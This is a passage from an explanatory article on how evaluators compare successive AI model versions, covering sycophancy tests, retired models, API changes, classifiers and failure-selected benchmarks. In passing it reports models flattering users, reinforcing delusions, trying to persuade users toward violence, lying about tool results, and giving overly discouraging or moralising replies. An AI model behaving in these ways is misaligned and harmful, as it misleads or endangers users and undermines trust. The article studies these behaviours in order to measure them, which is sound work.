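Averages can hide just as much when the evaluator measures behaviour other than accuracy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, two versions of xAI's chatbot, with the same scripted users. On a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 behaved differently, but the two versions' overall averages are almost the same, at 5.10 and 4.72, if refusals count as a neutral 5.

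Measured trends in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can depend heavily on how a test is worded. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model had to answer yes or no to a neutral question and to a leading one, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The study asked every model about both options in each decision so that a preference for one of them would cancel out.

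Under the original wording, older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", and newer ones agreed less. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. For five of six developers, it went from zero or positive to negative. But the trend weakened or disappeared when Parikh changed the neutral question.

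| Neutral question | Agreement with it | Average effect of "right?" | Correlation of the effect with release order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7 points | −0.50 |
| The same, after naming both cats' names | 31% | −1 point | −0.32 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17 points | −0.11 |

The effect of "right?" is measured against the neutral question, so it changes when agreement with the neutral question changes. With "Should I go with Luna?", both old and new models resisted the leading version, with no clear trend. An evaluator using only the first wording would have concluded that newer models had become resistant to sycophancy, while one using only the third would have seen little change.

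Other results suggest that the newer models resist only some phrasings. Nearly all models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average under the first wording. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of 106 models, including those that most resisted "right?". Parikh points out that if developers trained models on requests phrased like the test, the problem would look solved on a fixed test even if the models still gave in to other phrasings.

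A second battery deals with a different difficulty, the changing mix of developers over time. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts asking them to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on, and normally collected eight replies to each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. Each model's score reflects how rare its answers are among the other models' answers, so a low score means conventional answers.

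Parikh tested for a trend within each of six developers' lines and found that later releases were somewhat more conventional (a correlation of −0.27). Parikh tested within lines because comparing all old models with all new ones could produce a false trend. If the newest releases happened to come from companies whose models were always conventional, models in general would seem to be growing more conventional even if no company's models had changed.

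Even one developer's line can mix different kinds of model. Google's line runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship, to later Flash models, which are smaller and faster. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with each other, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Four of the six lines still became more conventional, while recent Claude models became less so.

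The census included 41 models that did not change between July and early October 2026. Over that period, their pooled answers shifted by 0.031 bits per category on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of answers. Two random halves of the same data differed by 0.028 bits. As a group, the models' answers therefore shifted hardly more than chance would produce, so changes in the measurement are unlikely to explain the differences between releases.

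Broader comparisons are harder to interpret. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts and measured how far apart their replies were in meaning. Between 2024 and 2026, replies changed much less from one release to the next than they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. However, the measured distance includes random variation between replies and does not show what changed or whether the change was good.

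In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a safety or fairness score for one model still holds for its successor. They tested three successive models from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points from one model to the next, compared with 2.2 points in simulations where nothing had changed. Of the changes between models, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's accuracy on a truthfulness test rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

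These results are good evidence against applying an old score to a new version, but weaker evidence about why the scores changed. Some comparisons also involved a change in model size, and one was between two sizes of Yi-1.5 published at the same time. The researchers limited replies to 64 tokens, even though one of the three prompt formats asked for reasoning before the answer, so some of the change may come from how the models format their replies. Every model answered the same 200 questions per test, but the researchers kept only the totals, so nobody can now count how many answers flipped between right and wrong or calculate paired error bars.

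### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some of the largest changes have happened without a new model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studies how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. The paper compares its results from early October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August on 14 opening prompts that both used.

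In August, gpt-5-chat-latest, tested through OpenAI's API, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) as protective behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, which makes it less likely that a difference in the grader or the simulated user caused the reversal.

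However, only the opening prompts were the same. After the first reply, Kimi K2, which simulated the user, responded to whatever ChatGPT had said, so the conversations could diverge. A modest change in early replies might have made the simulated user's messages calmer and every later turn easier. Whole conversations went very differently, but the result doesn't measure how differently the two versions would answer the same message mid-conversation.

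The result may not hold in the ChatGPT app either. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the app in October and found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the app.

Testing on two dates can show that a model changed, but daily testing can also show when and how suddenly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, the 30-day study of political judgments described earlier, found that Mistral's answers changed in a single step on 27 September 2026, when the company moved the account to a new system. The chatbot began writing longer comments and giving milder scores, and its average rating of its own certainty about presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. On five of the eight measures compared, every day's result after the switch was outside the range of the days before it.

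Mistral's scores differed more, on average, the further apart two days were. Most of that increase came from the one switch, because days far apart were more likely to fall on opposite sides of it. A summary of the whole month would therefore have wrongly suggested gradual drift. Mistral had been moving accounts in phases since 14 September, so two people using the chatbot on the same day may have been using different systems.

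The study also found temporary changes, which a before-and-after test could easily miss or misread. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date than usual for the end of its training data, and its comments were about 16% longer. Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At high effort it rated 8% of presidential actions as having no material effect, and at maximum effort 14%, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. An evaluator who had tested Opus 5 only on 18 September, one of the unusual days, would have compared Opus 5.5 with behavior that most Opus 5 users never saw.

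## Which inputs cannot be put to both versions?

Inputs drop out of the common set all the time, as companies retire models, change what their interfaces accept and delete conversations.

Losing inputs for reasons unrelated to how the model changed only makes the comparison less precise. For example, if a disk failure wipes out a random half of the inputs, the standard error grows by about 41%. But if the loss is related to the change, it biases the result, so the evaluator needs to know why inputs went missing.

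### Retired versions

After a developer retires a version, it can be compared with another version only on inputs for which someone saved its replies. Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release. The table gives some current dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI, with each version's lifespan measured from the date in its name.

| Version | Shutdown | Life | Notice |
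|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 2 months |

Academic publishing is slow compared with how long models stay available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used an AI model to find model names in 61,077 abstracts, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models. They found 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers. For 3,715 of these mentions (41.6%), the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. For 256, the company had already retired the model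 when the paper came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been retired when 57 of the 172 papers that used it were published.

The 41.6% is already too low, because GPT-4o had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their data. They counted 1,302 papers that used it, and any published after 14 January 2025 now fall within the two years.

Models can also be retired much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently eight open models identify the rules and conditions in a prompt. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the hosting company withdrew four of the eight. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study had been withdrawn. Because these models are open, someone with enough hardware could probably still run them, but on a different server setup, which can itself change the replies.

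Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so could still check them for accuracy and redo much of the analysis. An evaluator can also apply one new grader to saved replies from both versions. But with only saved replies, an evaluator cannot ask the old version a new question, collect more replies to reduce the noise, or run a null test on it. AI graders can also be retired. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, could not fully reproduce one mental-health benchmark because its original AI graders were no longer available, and newer ones gave the same replies lower scores.

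Relying on saved replies also limits the comparison to questions the older version was asked. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models will try to talk people into harmful beliefs and acts, such as joining a terrorist group. While they were developing the test, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. They had results from the March and May 2025 previews only for a slightly older list of topics, so they used that list to compare the previews with the June release. The June release made far fewer attempts on the most extreme topics. Attempts fell by about 50 percentage points on physical violence and on the sexual assault of minors.

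Kowal and colleagues tested both lists and call the difference negligible. They can only have tested versions that were still available once the new list existed, so their result is weaker evidence about the earlier previews. They had also reported their results to Google and credit their research with part of the improvement. If Google's engineers worked from the reported examples, the model may have improved more on the old topics than on topics nobody had reported, and results from the old list would overstate the improvement.

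Retirement can also distort the choice of baseline. In this study the May preview had a particularly high rate of attempts on extreme topics, and previews are often retired quickly. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice before retiring its own previews, and it can shorten any notice period for safety reasons. The versions with the worst behavior may therefore be among the first retired. Someone who later compares only the versions still available would miss both the problem and its repair.

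Developers could reverse much of this loss. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). But someone has to run stored weights before they can be tested, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic also exempted Claude Opus 3 from the usual shutdown, partly because it was popular, but The Decoder reports no similar commitment for future models. If developers choose which old versions to keep available by popularity, those versions will not be typical baselines.

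### Changed interfaces

Even when both versions are running, one may reject an input that the other accepts. Developers could once prefill Claude's reply by writing its first words and having the model continue from there. Anthropic ended support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Attackers can use prefilling to begin a harmful answer, so a safety test may contain many prefilled inputs. Leaving them out hides an improvement, because customers can no longer carry out that attack through the interface. Moving the prefilled words into the user's message allows the test to run on both versions, but it changes the input.

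When a setting is no longer available, a comparison can show a change that did not happen. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature parameter for every model, and earlier API versions reject non-default values for recent models. An evaluator who tested the old model only at temperature 0 therefore cannot test a new Claude model at the same setting. If the old model showed a behaviour in 2% of replies at the default temperature, it may never have shown it at temperature 0, so the new model can seem to have acquired it.

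Companies also restrict the inputs that old versions accept. On 30 April 2026, Anthropic cut the largest input for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 from 1 million tokens to 200,000. Both models stayed in service, but evaluators could no longer give them documents above the new limit. If a successor improves most on very long documents, a comparison limited to shorter ones will understate its improvement.

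Some mismatches cause no error. Claude Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than the previous Sonnet did. If an evaluator sets the same token limit for both versions' replies, Sonnet 5 has room for about 23% less text. More of its replies will be cut off, and it may seem less thorough than the previous version.

Recorded reasoning causes a similar problem in long conversations. Recent Claude models reason before they reply, and developers send that reasoning back with later turns so that the model can build on it. Claude Fable 5.1 can read Fable 5's reasoning, but Fable 5 cannot read Fable 5.1's. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API leaves out reasoning that a model cannot read, and the model answers without it. If an evaluator replays conversations recorded with Fable 5.1 on both versions, only Fable 5.1 gets the earlier reasoning, which favours the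 newer version. Replaying conversations recorded with Fable 5 avoids this.

Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so an outside auditor who replays a customer's conversation from any other account gets answers produced without that reasoning. A field in the API's response lists any reasoning the API left out, and evaluators should check that field before they trust a replay.

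### Missing conversations

Some past conversations cannot be put to both versions because users have deleted them, companies have discarded the logs, or privacy rules prohibit their use. People are probably more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet formula. If a developer retrained a model to handle emotional distress differently, its responses to the missing conversations would change more than its responses to the rest, so a test on the surviving ones would understate the change, whether good or bad.

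A paired comparison can leave out whole groups of customers. Some have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, so these customers cannot send it the inputs they send to older models. If hospitals and law firms are more likely than others to want such agreements, a comparison involving Fable 5 will contain too little medical and legal work.

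Removing personal details makes more conversations usable, but it changes the input. When developers delete personal data from a recorded Claude conversation, Anthropic tells them to also remove all the model's reasoning after the first place where the data appears. Both versions can answer the edited conversation, but without the reasoning that guided the original work. The loss is greatest when the data appears early in a long task.

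Losing test files is usually less serious. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Evals service, which developers used to run tests, and on 17 August Anthropic closed an older tool that stored prompts and tests. A team that forgot to export its tests lost them for a reason unrelated to how any model had changed. If the remaining tests are otherwise similar, the loss only makes the team's comparison less precise.

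### Dates and live websites

The correct answers to some questions, such as the price of a share or the name of a minister, change over time. While both versions are available, an evaluator can put such a question to both on the same day and grade the replies against the same facts. Once the old version is no longer available, only its earlier reply is left, and the correct answer may have changed by the time the new version is asked.

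Web search can also give the two versions different inputs. On 18 May 2026, Anthropic's search tool began to return more detailed data from US company filings. Claude Opus 4.7 had come out in April, and Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. An evaluator who asked each model the same financial questions in its launch week would have given Opus 4.8 better data, and could easily have credited the model with improvements that came from the data.

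Evaluators can save the pages that the old version retrieved and give them to both versions. This tests how well each version uses a given page, but it can't show whether the new version has become better at searching, because neither version searches. Leaving out questions about current affairs altogether probably understates how much new versions have improved, because they usually have more recent training data.

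### Questions dropped from the test

Test designers often remove questions that models have already solved, and the effect depends on which version solved them. Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version gets 50 of those wrong but 100 of the other 300 right, so its true gain is 5 percentage points.

| Questions kept | Number | Old version correct | New version correct | Change |
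|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 750 | +5 points |
| Those the old version got wrong | 300 | 0 | 100 | +33 points |
| Those the new version got wrong | 250 | 50 | 0 | −20 points |

When designers make a test harder for the next release, they normally drop the questions the old version solved. Those are the only questions on which the new version could have done worse, so a comparison on the harder test will make the new version look better than it is. Dropping the questions the new version solved would instead remove every gain.

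Keeping leaked questions can be a greater mistake than removing them. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that training models on test questions creates an illusion of quality. If a question leaked after the old version was trained but before the new one was, the new version may score better on it because it memorized the answer. Removing such questions eliminates this false gain. It also makes the comparison less precise, but the evaluator loses nothing else unless the leaked questions covered something that the remaining ones do not.

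Removing faulty questions can also bias the result. Evaluators who look for faults only among the new version's failures will remove the questions that unfairly penalised it and keep some that unfairly penalised the old one, which favours the new version. They can avoid this bias by checking every question on which the versions disagree. If both versions answered correctly but lost a mark because the answer key was wrong, dropping the question leaves the gap in marks unchanged.

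### Tasks the old version could not attempt

Sometimes the old version cannot give a meaningful answer to an input. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for operating a web browser and offered it with five models, the oldest of them Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was not among them, so there is no Opus 4.7 score to subtract if an evaluator wants to know whether a new version is more likely than Opus 4.7 to buy something without permission while using the tool.

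When the old version cannot attempt some tasks, the evaluator can leave them out or score the old version as having done nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are browser tasks that only the new version can attempt, and it does something harmful in five of them. On the other 900, harmful replies fall from 18 to nine. If the evaluator leaves out the browser tasks, the harmful rate falls from 2% to 1%. If the old version counts as harmless on them, the rate over all 1,000 inputs falls only from 1.8% to 1.4%.

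The first figure describes how behaviour changed on work that both versions can do. The second is closer to the release's effect on total harm, although some people would have found another way to do the browser tasks, with its own risks. An evaluator who reports only the first figure leaves out the new harms and benefits from tasks that only the new version can do. These tasks may matter most for a release whose main purpose is to let the model act more independently.

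### Blocked and unscorable replies

An input can reach both versions and still produce only one usable score. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its replies. When a classifier intervenes, the API reports a refusal, which an evaluator's software may treat as missing data.

Suppose the old version gives harmful replies to ten of 100 risky prompts. Classifiers on the new version block 20 prompts, including eight of those ten, and the new version still gives harmful replies to the other two. If the evaluator discards the 20 blocked prompts, each version has two harmful replies out of 80, and the two seem equally safe. But users would have seen harmful replies fall from ten to two. In a test of helpfulness, discarding blocked prompts makes the new version look better than it is, because it hides harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

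Developers can also set the API to send refused requests to another model automatically. An evaluator who leaves this option on may mistake the other model's reply for the new version's and grade it as such.

The evaluator's own software can lose replies as well. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later withdrew the claim because the testing software cut off any reply that took more than 60 seconds. Both companies make models that reason at length before answering, and the time limit is now the leading explanation for the missing replies. Sarkar could not confirm this because the models had been retired.

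Sarkar then tried one prompt on 11 other models and found a second problem. Eight of them returned no usable answer with a limit of 1,500 tokens, but all eight succeeded with 8,000. A new version that reasons for longer than its predecessor will therefore lose more replies under the same limit, probably on the hardest questions. Counting the lost replies as wrong makes the new version look worse than it is, and ignoring them makes it look better.

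Two versions of the MiniMax model in the same study show how misleading this can be. Sarkar measured how much the structure a model found in a prompt overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical. M2.1 averaged 0.96 on the three prompts where it had enough successful runs, and M2.7 averaged 0.70 on six. Only two prompts were in both groups, and both versions scored 1.00 on them, so the apparent fall in consistency came entirely from prompts where only one version had a score.

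A complete reply can also have no score because nobody anticipated it. In many tests of search systems, people judge only the documents that a group of existing systems ranked highly. Dietz and colleagues point out that newer kinds of system often find documents that nobody has judged. Evaluators commonly count these as irrelevant, which penalises the new system for finding useful documents that its predecessors missed. If they ignore the unjudged documents instead, they compare the systems only on the sort of result that older ones produced. Having people judge the new documents removes the bias, but evaluators have to pay for this again whenever a new system searches differently.

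## How does the way inputs are chosen distort the measured change?

Evaluators often choose inputs that the old version got wrong, to see whether the new version fixes them. This favours the new version in two ways. Some of the old failures happened by chance and would not recur even if the old version were run again. The choice also leaves out the inputs that the old version handled well, which is where most new faults would appear.

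### Failures that go away by themselves

Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded conversations. The old version fails half the time on 1,000 of them and 5% of the time on the other 9,000, but the company doesn't know which are which. It runs the old version once on each conversation and collects about 950 failures, roughly 500 from the first group and 450 from the second.

If the company runs the same version again on those 950 conversations, the version will fail on about 250 of the 500 and 22 of the 450, or 29% of all 950. Failures seem to have fallen by 71%, although nothing has changed. A new version that behaved exactly like the old one would show the same apparent improvement.

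This is regression to the mean. The total number of failures has not fallen, because a second run would also fail on about 678 of the 9,050 conversations that the old version passed the first time. The company misses those failures because it re-ran only the conversations that had failed.

Write f(x) for the chance that the old version fails on input x. An input enters the selected set with probability f(x), so the expected failure rate on a second run is

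E(f²) / E(f) = E(f) + Var(f) / E(f)

In the example this is 0.02725 / 0.095, or 28.7%. The size of the false improvement depends on how random the failures are. An unchanged model would seem to have cut failures by about 90% if every conversation had the same 9.5% chance of failure, but would show no false improvement if each conversation either always failed or never did. Wang's finding that randomness in replies usually adds more noise than differences between questions do suggests that the effect will often be large.

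Requiring two failures in a row only partly corrects the distortion. About 272 conversations would qualify, and the unchanged version would fail on only 46% of them the next time. Random grading mistakes add to the distortion. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of good replies will add about 270 conversations to the 950 real failures, and most of those 270 will pass when checked again.

### Anthropic's stress test

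Anthropic used inputs of this kind to test whether it had made Claude less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic more often when users pushed back, which they did most often about relationships. Anthropic identified common forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It then trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on synthetic relationship scenarios based on these forms.

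Anthropic tested new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave each model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across personal guidance conversations as a whole.

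The test is deliberately hard. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a model that reads sycophantic replies as its own has to depart from what it seems to have said before. The conversations also contain situations in which some version of Claude has already replied badly. The rates on this test are therefore weak evidence of how often users encounter sycophancy, and the halving doesn't imply that the 25% rate in relationship conversations would fall to 12.5%.

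How Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 partly determines whether the halving is a fair comparison. According to the caption to the results, models continued the conversations and graders scored the new response, which suggests that Opus 4.6 also wrote fresh replies. If so, regression to the mean cannot explain the difference, because an identical successor would have scored the same as Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had instead reused the sycophantic replies that got the conversations selected, regression to the mean could account for much of the fall.

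The measured change also depends on which models' failures were used to select the conversations. The post mentions only "prior Claude versions" and does not say whether they included Opus 4.6, though they may have, since its examples include failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6. If so, the test gives extra weight to Opus 4.6's weaknesses but no extra weight to weaknesses that are new in Opus 4.7. Anthropic could check for this bias by reporting results separately for conversations with models older than both. Those results would be less biased, but probably not unbiased, because Opus 4.6 may share more weaknesses with the older models than Opus 4.7 does.

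Anthropic cautions that it can't tell how much the new training data contributed to the improvement, because many other things change between generations of a model. To find out, it would need a counterfactual, such as a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic scenarios.

An earlier Anthropic post on users' wellbeing gives some idea of how much the choice of inputs matters. It compares Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on three tests about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often each version failed to respond appropriately.

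| Inputs | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Long test conversations | 44% | 14% | 68% |
| Real conversations begun by older Claude models, which sometimes handled them badly | 64% | 9% | 86% |

The tests differ in format as well as in how Anthropic chose the inputs, so selection may explain only part of the spread. Still, someone who saw only the last row would judge the update very differently from someone who saw only the first.

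### Repairs are easy to find and new faults are not

Suppose a new version fixes the weakness in the company's 1,000 troublesome conversations, where it now fails only 5% of the time, but acquires an equally bad weakness on a different 1,000. Users see as many failures as before, about 950 in 10,000. But on the 950 conversations the company selected, the new version fails 7% of the time. Even if the company reruns the old version on those conversations and measures a 29% failure rate, failures will seem to have fallen by 74%, because the selected set contains about 500 conversations affected by the old weakness and only about 50 affected by the new one.

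Cacioli's comparison of Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 shows how lopsided such a set can be. Excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, Qwen 2.5 answered 273 questions correctly in at most two of ten replies. Qwen 3 was reliably better on 83% of these and reliably worse on none. Qwen 2.5 answered another 218 correctly in at least eight of ten replies, and accuracy reliably changed on 81% of those, mostly for the worse. An evaluator who tested only the first group would have seen a large improvement, and one who tested only the second would have seen a large decline, but accuracy over all 2,000 questions rose by 2.8 points.

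Sometimes the new fault is the opposite of the old one. In a sycophancy test that used a broad set of older conversations, not filtered for bad replies, Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, and says this pushback can feel excessive to users. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. If evaluators choose conversations because Claude was too agreeable in them, and grade the new replies only for sycophancy, a model that has become too harsh will score very well.

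### Benchmarks made of questions that models failed

Many public tests are also built from questions that models failed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, by trying each proposed question on leading models of the day and rejecting those the models could answer. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions.

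Models of that generation scored low but above zero on the finished exam, partly because a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. An evaluator who assumed the old models would score zero would therefore see progress in a successor that was no better. But this false gain can be no larger than the old models' low scores, so regression to the mean cannot explain a large rise.

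The filter also makes it hard to find abilities a new version has lost. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this kind of filtering can systematically remove inputs that test skills the task requires but the filtering model has already mastered.

Filtering can also be unfair to models related to the filtering model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared how models ranked before and after different models had filtered the test. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and a model never rose when the filter shared its pretrained base. Successive versions of a product may also share a base. If they do, a set filtered on the old version could make both versions look worse than a competitor's model, and the old version look worse than the new one.

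Keeping only the questions that a model fails raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and the filtering model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. If its answers never match a wrong key, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

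*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or not physical. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. A question about metal fatigue, for example, assumed a limit of ten million cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice. The review covered only physics, so the share of wrong answers in the whole exam could be quite different.

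Questions that every model misses are also suspect. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key listed checking the pulse. No clinician independently reviewed the questions, so some may be hard rather than faulty.

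Kübler and colleagues advise dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, but earlier models' scores are an imperfect guide to which questions those are. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a procedure that removes very easy questions and those on which earlier models' scores hardly varied. But a question that one model answers consistently can still flip with the next. Llama 3 always missed 906 of Cacioli's 2,000 questions and always got 524 right, and Llama 3.1 gave a different result at least once on 382 or more of those 1,430 questions.

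### Choosing inputs more fairly

The remedy that takes the least work is to run the old version again on the selected inputs. The evaluator uses the first run only to choose the inputs, then compares the new version with the second run. This removes regression to the mean, but the old version's weaknesses still determine which inputs are in the test.

Symmetric selection deals with much of that problem. The evaluator runs both versions on every candidate input, keeps each input that either version failed, and then runs both again on those inputs. If the new version has lost one weakness but gained an equally bad one, inputs that expose either weakness have the same chance of getting into the test.

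Even so, the test will contain too many inputs with a concentrated fault and too few with a widespread but mild one. Suppose the new version's failure rate drops from 50% to 5% on the 1,000 troublesome conversations but rises from 5% to 10% on the other 9,000. Each version fails on about 950 of the 10,000. Symmetric selection would select 525 of the 1,000 troublesome conversations but only 1,305 of the other 9,000, about one in seven.

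The table shows the change in failures that each method would report, on average, in three cases where the true overall change is zero.

| Inputs and scoring | New version identical | Fault moves elsewhere | Concentrated fault becomes a mild, widespread one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version's failures, first replies reused | −71% | −93% | −93% |
| Old version's failures, both versions run afresh | 0 | −74% | −74% |
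| Either version's failures, both run afresh | 0 | 0 | −52% |
| Random draw, weighted if necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who has run both versions on all 10,000 conversations can measure the overall change correctly from the first-run totals, about 950 failures for each version, without a second run. Symmetric selection is still a good way to choose conversations for people to read to find out what changed.

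If running every input is too expensive, the evaluator can draw inputs at random and weight them. A company that wants many old failures in its sample could keep all 950 and add a random 950 of the 9,050 conversations that the old version passed. Each added conversation then represents about 9.5 conversations. An identical new version would fail on about 272 of the old failures and 71 of the added conversations. Multiplying the 71 by 9.5 gives roughly 678, and adding the 272 gives 950, the same as the old version's total, so the company would correctly find no change. Weighting adds noise, because each failure among the added conversations raises the total by about 9.5. Chance alone would typically shift the 678 by about 77.

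Some evaluators use an AI model to write the test, which inevitably influences the questions. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates tests of whether AI-written code is secure, checked for this bias by building 40 more scenarios with a different set of models. It then compared the models that had built each set of scenarios with models that had built neither. It found no systematic bias, and the two sets of scenarios ranked the models in nearly the same order. Evaluators could check a failure filter similarly by building one set from the old version's failures and another from the new version's, then running both versions afresh on each. If each version does worse on the set built from its own failures, the choice of filter is affecting the result.

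Evaluators can also search equally hard for failures in both versions and compare how difficult the failures are to find. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* suggests holding such competitions occasionally, alongside frequent testing on an ordinary benchmark not filtered for failures.

Weighting works only if every input in the target population had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Conversations from a feedback button don't meet that condition, because users decide which ones to share. Anthropic could remove the bias introduced by choosing sycophantic conversations if it also sampled shared conversations that went well, but the result would still apply only to conversations people chose to share.

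## How well do replayed conversations predict behaviour after release?

Drawing inputs at random from real traffic avoids the distortions that come from picking failures. OpenAI does this and calls the method deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, it uses the new version to replay a random sample of recent conversations and forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. After the release, it can check the forecasts by counting the same misbehaviour in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for three releases. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but for the one release with forecasts registered in advance, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

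### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the deployed version Y and the candidate for release X. The method has five steps.

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real product.
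3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Researchers add any important new kinds to their list of categories, freeze the AI grader's instructions for each category, and measure how often X's replies fall into it. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecasts.

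In the paper's notation, X → Y means replies by model X to prefixes from Y. For any category of misbehaviour, r(X → Y) is the rate in the simulation, and r(X) is the rate once people are using X. The method uses r(X → Y) to estimate r(X).

If Y also generates new responses to the same prefixes, the difference r(X → Y) − r(Y → Y) is an ordinary same-input comparison. Forecasting r(X) is harder because the simulation has to match the real product closely enough to get the absolute level right, and the old prefixes have to resemble the conversations people will have with X.

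### The test

Williams and colleagues studied the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts for 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as lying about a tool's results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

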